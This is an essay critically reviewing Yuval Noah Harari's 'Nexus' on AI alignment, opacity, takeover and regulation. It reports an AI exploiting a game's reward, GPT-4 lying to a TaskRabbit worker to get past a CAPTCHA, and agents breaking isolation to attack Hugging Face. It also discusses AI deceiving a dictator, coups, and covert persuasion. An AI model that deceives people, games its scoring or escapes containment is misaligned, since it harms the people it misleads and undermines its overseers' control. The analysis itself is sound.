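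Computers make this old problem worse because they may find means that no person would have considered. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets again and again. It kept crashing and catching fire but scored about 20 per cent more than human players. A human player would have known that this was not the point of a race. Harari also uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a powerful AI that is told to make paperclips and destroys the world to make as many as it can.

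The boat is a clearer example of a misaligned AI than Facebook's algorithm. OpenAI's researchers wanted the boat to win the race and it didn't, whereas Facebook's managers wanted engagement and got it. The algorithm was fairly well aligned with the company, which was itself badly aligned with the people of Myanmar. Better engineering can help with the boat, but it would not have helped much in Myanmar unless managers had been willing to give up some engagement.

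Clausewitz advises making every smaller goal serve the final one, so somebody has to know what the final goal is. Harari considers two ways philosophers have tried to find it, and rejects both.

The first approach is to follow universal rules, as Immanuel Kant proposed, such as never killing other people because you would not want everyone to kill. Harari objects that people can keep the rule but change who counts as a person. The Nazis did this to Jews, and many in Myanmar did it to the Rohingya. He thinks computers could avoid the prohibition even more easily. Because a computer is not an organism, it could accept a universal rule that allows killing organisms without putting itself in danger.

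The other approach, utilitarianism, judges actions by their results and tries to reduce suffering. Harari objects that nobody knows how to measure suffering. During the COVID-19 pandemic, lockdowns saved lives and made millions of people miserable, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. Utilitarians can also justify terrible things now by promising an enormous benefit later. Harari concludes that, in practice, societies have taken their final goals from the shared stories that hold them together, and that these stories may be as false as the belief in witches.

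These are serious problems for anyone who wants to write down one goal for a very powerful machine to maximise, but they do not explain what went wrong in Myanmar. Kantians and utilitarians would agree, despite their differences, that a company should not recommend calls for mass murder. People can often agree on what a system must not do without agreeing on its ultimate purpose, just as a country can outlaw murder without adopting an official philosophy. Harari shows that a complete answer is out of reach, but even a partial one would have helped a lot in Myanmar.

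### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA

Harari's second example of an agent comes from a safety test in 2023. Before releasing its model GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, check whether it could do dangerous things by itself. One obstacle was a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. GPT-4 couldn't solve it, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

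Harari correctly emphasises that nobody told GPT-4 to lie or what lie to tell, but the testers did more than his version suggests. A researcher gave GPT-4 the idea of using TaskRabbit and, because it could not operate a web browser, carried out its instructions on the site. The testers know that GPT-4 "decided" not to reveal that it was a robot because they had asked it to write out its reasoning. They also concluded that the versions they tested could not copy themselves and gather resources without help. The AI Incident Database files the case under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", but the testers set the goal, and people largely made the plan, to which GPT-4 added a convincing excuse.

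### Whether talk of agents excuses the companies

Many researchers think it is a mistake to call such systems agents at all. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that large models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A language model does this by condensing an enormous amount of human writing. On this view, GPT-4's excuse was impressive in roughly the way a very good library is, because people have written down countless excuses and the model produced one that suited the situation.

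Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people reorganised their work around them. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and reject the idea that AI will determine its own future.

These views strengthen the moral objection to Harari. If an algorithm "decided to spread hate-filled conspiracy theories", as he writes, then the culprit is software that no court can punish. Meta's managers chose the goal, paid the publishers and ignored the warnings, but he attributes the decision to the algorithm. A company could happily agree that its product did something nobody could have foreseen.

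Harari wants companies to be liable for what their algorithms do. He calls the algorithm an editor because an editor's employer is responsible for what the paper prints. When Meta admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence, he complained that the admission put most of the blame on users. Some people close to the case reasoned similarly. Facebook's internal memo of March 2020 said that actively ranking content "makes us responsible for any harm caused by exposure to that content", and Sidoti thinks the algorithms increase the company's direct liability. So calling software an agent doesn't have to excuse the firm behind it, but Harari would make this clearer if he named the managers as often as the algorithms.

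I also side with the critics on the more basic question about Myanmar, because the engagement goal, the payments and the neglected warnings explain more than the algorithm's choice of means does.

 Decisions by people account for most of what happened there, even if the software supplied some of the means.

That is harder to say about the AI systems of 2026, which can work on a task for hours or days and operate computers without a researcher carrying out the actions for them. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test, joined in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. This resembles the boat in the lagoon much more than Facebook, because the agents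 used means that went against what the company wanted. It also fits Harari's definition without the help that GPT-4 needed in 2023.

Kapoor and Narayanan have also adjusted their position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, though they still argue that the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They may be right about the pace, and models may still owe most of their abilities to human culture. But a model, unlike a library, can break into another organisation's computers. OpenAI remains responsible for the test and for the failed isolation, even though nobody there had to choose Hugging Face as a target.

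## Alien intelligence, computer bureaucracies and the proposed rules

When software chooses methods that nobody at the company picked, the people affected will want to know how it reached its choice. Harari doubts that they will always be able to find out, which is why he reads "AI" as "alien intelligence". By "alien" he means, as he told Noema, that AI makes decisions and processes information in a fundamentally different way from humans, and is not organic. Nexus adds that AI becomes "more alien" as it depends less on human designs.

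His main example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, it played a move that, by its own estimate, a human would choose about once in ten thousand times. Commentators suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Johnson notes Harari's point that even AlphaGo's creators could not explain the move. In July 2026 Harari told El País that AlphaGo had invented a new way to play, and that an AI weapon could likewise invent another weapon.

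Opacity matters more when a program judges people. A bank clerk who refuses a loan can usually give two or three reasons, such as a low income or an unpaid debt. A learning system may instead find faint patterns in thousands of details about past borrowers, and each detail changes the score only slightly. Even if the bank printed out every detail and its weight, the applicant would have nothing she could recognise as a reason or argue against.

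Johnson objects that language models predict the next word from patterns in human writing, so they are "aggregate human" and hardly alien. He points out that artists complain that these models copy them, which would be odd if the output were alien. He is right about where the material comes from, but a system can learn from human writing and still process it differently from humans. Philosophy Now calls AI a simulation of thought and not thinking as humans know it, which is close to what Harari means by alien. Some systems do not start from human material. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned only by playing itself and beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none.

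### How much researchers can now explain

Research in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, has made AI's alien quality less mysterious. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer, another determined that the last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The model's explanation came from human writing but its procedure did not, which poses a problem for both Johnson and Harari. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

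People can also learn from an alien way of playing. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap* (2025), Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero, a relative of AlphaGo, and taught them to four grandmasters. All four got better at finding the program's moves.

By late 2026, the parts of a model look easier to interpret than most specialists had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. But knowing what the neurons do is still not enough to explain a particular decision, just as someone who knows what every employee of a ministry does may have no idea why the ministry refused a permit. A borrower who is refused a loan also usually has no access to the model.

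### A takeover without a revolt

Harari thinks films such as *The Terminator* have made people complacent, because they see no robot army around them. He compares AI to the best tax lawyer in the United States, who alone on the savannah is weaker than any lion, but within the American legal system is more powerful than all the lions in the world because she knows how to use it. He argues that AI does not need to build factories or weapons if people put it into banks, universities and armies that already have power. "AI bureaucrats" will then decide who gets a loan, a job or a university place.

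An official may still sign each decision, but how carefully they check it can vary widely. Harari cites the war in Gaza, where Israeli forces used AI to find targets. Some people told him that officers bombed what the software picked with very little checking, while others said that analysts reviewed every target thoroughly. Harari isn't sure whom to believe and suspects that practice changed during the war. Either practice would satisfy a rule that a human must approve each strike.

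Harari next describes software that deals mostly with other software. One program posts a fake story, another detects it and warns others, and a trading program interprets the activity as the start of a political crisis and sells shares. A financial panic could begin before any person noticed. Something similar happened on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push US share prices down by several per cent within minutes. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then halted trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

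That safeguard worked because engineers had built it in advance for one market. Harari doubts that a general kill switch would work, because once hospitals, schools and armies all depend on AI, nobody can shut it off everywhere. He compares the idea to coal and oil companies promising a century ago to "pull the plug" on industry if pollution got out of hand.

### One risk score, from questionnaire to appeal

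Harari's example from the courts is Eric Loomis, whom police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested in 2013 in a car used in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, officials ran his details through COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It combines criminal records with answers to a questionnaire and compares the defendant with a large group of earlier offenders. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk, and the judge mentioned the score when he sentenced him to six years in prison.

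Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the program had calculated it. He could check his own answers, but the company treated the weights as a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. The trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the court held that judges could consider such scores as long as they did not rely on them to decide whether or how long to imprison someone. It also required a written warning about the program's limits, including the secrecy and doubts about its treatment of minorities. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

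The warning is a weak self-correcting mechanism. It alerts the judge that the score may be wrong, but gives no way to check whether it is wrong about this defendant. Later events won't reveal the error either, because someone in prison cannot show that he would have stayed out of trouble if he had been free. Lenders have the same problem with people they refuse, who never get the chance to repay.

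But COMPAS is a poor example of alien intelligence. Dressel and Farid, in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), matched its accuracy of about 65 per cent with a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. Loomis could not see the calculation because a company kept it secret, and a court could have ordered the company to disclose it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar problem in February 2025, after an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract following an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how personal data had led to the result. A complex formula would not be enough, and a company that claims trade secrets must show them to a court or regulator. Companies can explain simple scores this way, but they might not be able to give an understandable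 account of a model that weighs thousands of details.

### Why a dictator may be easier to control

Harari says AI might favour dictatorships, because it improves with the amounts of data that used to overwhelm their central governments. But dictatorships would still leave the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

Harari also warns dictators that AI could threaten them. Powerful subordinates murdered, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while none fell to a democratic revolution. The emperor Tiberius withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what he heard. An AI that filters a dictator's reports would be in the same position, and it would have to win over only one paranoid person. In one of the book's scenarios, a security algorithm tells the leader at night that his defence minister is planning a coup and asks for permission to kill him. The leader has no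 independent court or newspaper to check the story. In a democracy, an AI would have to deceive many people who do not trust one another.

The argument is good but incomplete, though Tiberius did find out about Sejanus and had him executed. It leaves out that human subordinates also limit dictators. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a leader with loyal AI systems would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. This could make dictators more secure, and could help an elected leader become one. Whether AI does more to threaten or strengthen such leaders depends on whether it really obeys them, and Harari's scenario assumes that it does not.

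### The rules he proposes

Harari offers democracies four principles for living with computers that know a great deal about everyone:

- **Benevolence.** Whoever collects a person's data should use it to help that person, as a doctor does. This is meant to stop companies from using it to manipulate their customers.
- **Decentralisation.** Police, health and insurance records should stay apart, even if merging them would be more efficient, so that nobody can control people by controlling one database.
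- **Mutuality.** If governments and companies watch citizens more closely, citizens must be able to watch them too.
- **Room for change and rest.** A system should neither fix people in the category that a prediction put them in nor force them to keep remaking themselves.

Parts of the proposed rules are law in the European Union. Its data protection rules, in force since 2018, restrict the use of data for new purposes. Its Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms give approved researchers access to data. Its AI Act has banned some forms of social scoring since February 2025. The act's stricter rules for software that scores borrowers or assists judges were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The United States has no general federal privacy law.

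Harari thinks companies should be liable for what their algorithms recommend, but US courts disagree about whether they are. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a mother sue TikTok after its algorithm recommended a "blackout challenge" video to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, much as Harari treats recommendations as an editor's choices. In 2025 another appeals court sided with Facebook in a similar dispute. The EU has extended its product liability rules to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but these rules cover harms such as injury and property damage, not hatred stirred up by a feed.

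Harari also wants well-staffed public institutions that can respond to dangers as they appear, since nobody can list them all beforehand. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is an early example. He wants countries to agree on some global rules even while they compete, as football teams do at a World Cup. The United Nations set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI in 2025, but neither can bind the United States or China.

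### Testing the ban on fake humans

Harari's most specific proposal is to ban bots that pass as human. Governments outlaw counterfeit money because people would otherwise stop trusting money, and he argues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that they should outlaw counterfeit people for the same reason. He worries that bots will befriend voters to change their opinions, and that citizens will no longer know whether they are debating one another or bots.

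Bots are persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did. AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

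AI outperformed human debaters, but not by seeming human. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

Labelling a chatbot as AI may therefore not help much. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this by having 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without a label, the chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent notice that it was AI, it moved opinion by 13.1 points. When the notice also revealed the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

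At least 98 per cent of participants in every group, labelled or not, knew that they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. A fairer test of Harari's ban would use bots that pass as people. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran something like it in 2024 and 2025, when they secretly posted AI comments on a Reddit debating forum, some written as invented people such as a trauma counsellor. Their draft, *Can AI change your view?* (2025), reported that the comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones, and that no user suggested AI had written them. After an outcry, the researchers did not publish the study. It had no comparison group in which the comments were labelled as AI, so it can't show how much the disguise contributed.

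Harari's fear of slow persuasion by a trusted companion has less support so far. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), studied 3,160 people. A chatbot argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, hiding its aim of persuading them but not the fact that it was a bot. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The result suggests that long acquaintance does not automatically give a bot much influence, though a companion that someone has confided in for years may be different.

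On this evidence, a ban would not make AI much less persuasive. The comparison with money gives a better reason for a ban. Voters and politicians judge partly by how many people seem to hold an opinion, and one operator with ten thousand fake citizens can falsify that number without persuading anyone. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's suggestion that campaigns be required to disclose their instructions to the bot looks more useful against persuasion itself. They add that regulators would need to audit these disclosures, since a campaign could lie.

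The law mostly requires disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. In California, it has been illegal since 2019 to use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to remind users regularly that they are not human, and California's own rules for companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. Maine and Utah have narrower disclosure laws for business. In much of the United States, it is still legal to use a bot that poses as a lonely voter to make friends, without aiming to sell anything or influence an election.

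### Harari's position in 2026

Harari's warnings have become more urgent since *Nexus* appeared. In 2024 he compared ChatGPT to an amoeba and expected the AI equivalent of a *Tyrannosaurus rex* in 2040 or 2050. In October 2026, when the journalist Maria Ressa asked him on a London stage how much time was left, he said nobody had any idea. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) reports that he does not want to stop AI altogether, because existing systems can do a lot of good in medicine and transport. He advised "don't race to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, and called that race ideological and "almost religious".

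He defended this by saying that there is no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one, and that chickens don't control humans. But in his own account of history, politicians and priests regularly give orders to physicists who reason better than they do. The physicists do need the politicians' money and police, whereas a superintelligence might not need anything from people for long. That possibility is enough to justify caution, even if less intelligent entities can sometimes control more intelligent ones.

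At Davos in January he had also asked whether countries should recognise AIs as legal persons. Digital Watch reports that he warned of tensions between countries if some do so and others refuse. Recognition would allow an AI bureaucrat to own property and sue, rather than only assist an official. Idaho and Utah have already ruled out legal personhood for AIs.

Critics on the left think Harari focuses on the wrong thing. *Harari ve Suleyman'ın Yapay Zekâ Beklentisi* (Kalaycı, 2026) responds to his conversation with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, and accuses the two men of sharing the ideology of monopoly capital. In *Nexus*, though, Harari does criticise companies' lobbying and asks how to tax firms that take users' data instead of money. In September 2026 he told Abe (2026), in *A las grandes tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia les resultan irrelevantes*, that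 big technology companies find compassion, empathy and democracy irrelevant.

The charge that his remedies are vague is harder to answer. When Gardels asked how to slow the spread of AI through human institutions, Harari replied that people should first understand the problem and not rush to solutions. That was reasonable advice in 2024, but it gives a regulator nothing to enforce. His rule of benevolence has the same problem. A doctor can put the patient first because the patient, an insurer or the state pays for the treatment. An advertising company earns its money from advertisers, not users, and Harari does not say who should make up the difference when using people's data in their best interest brings in less.
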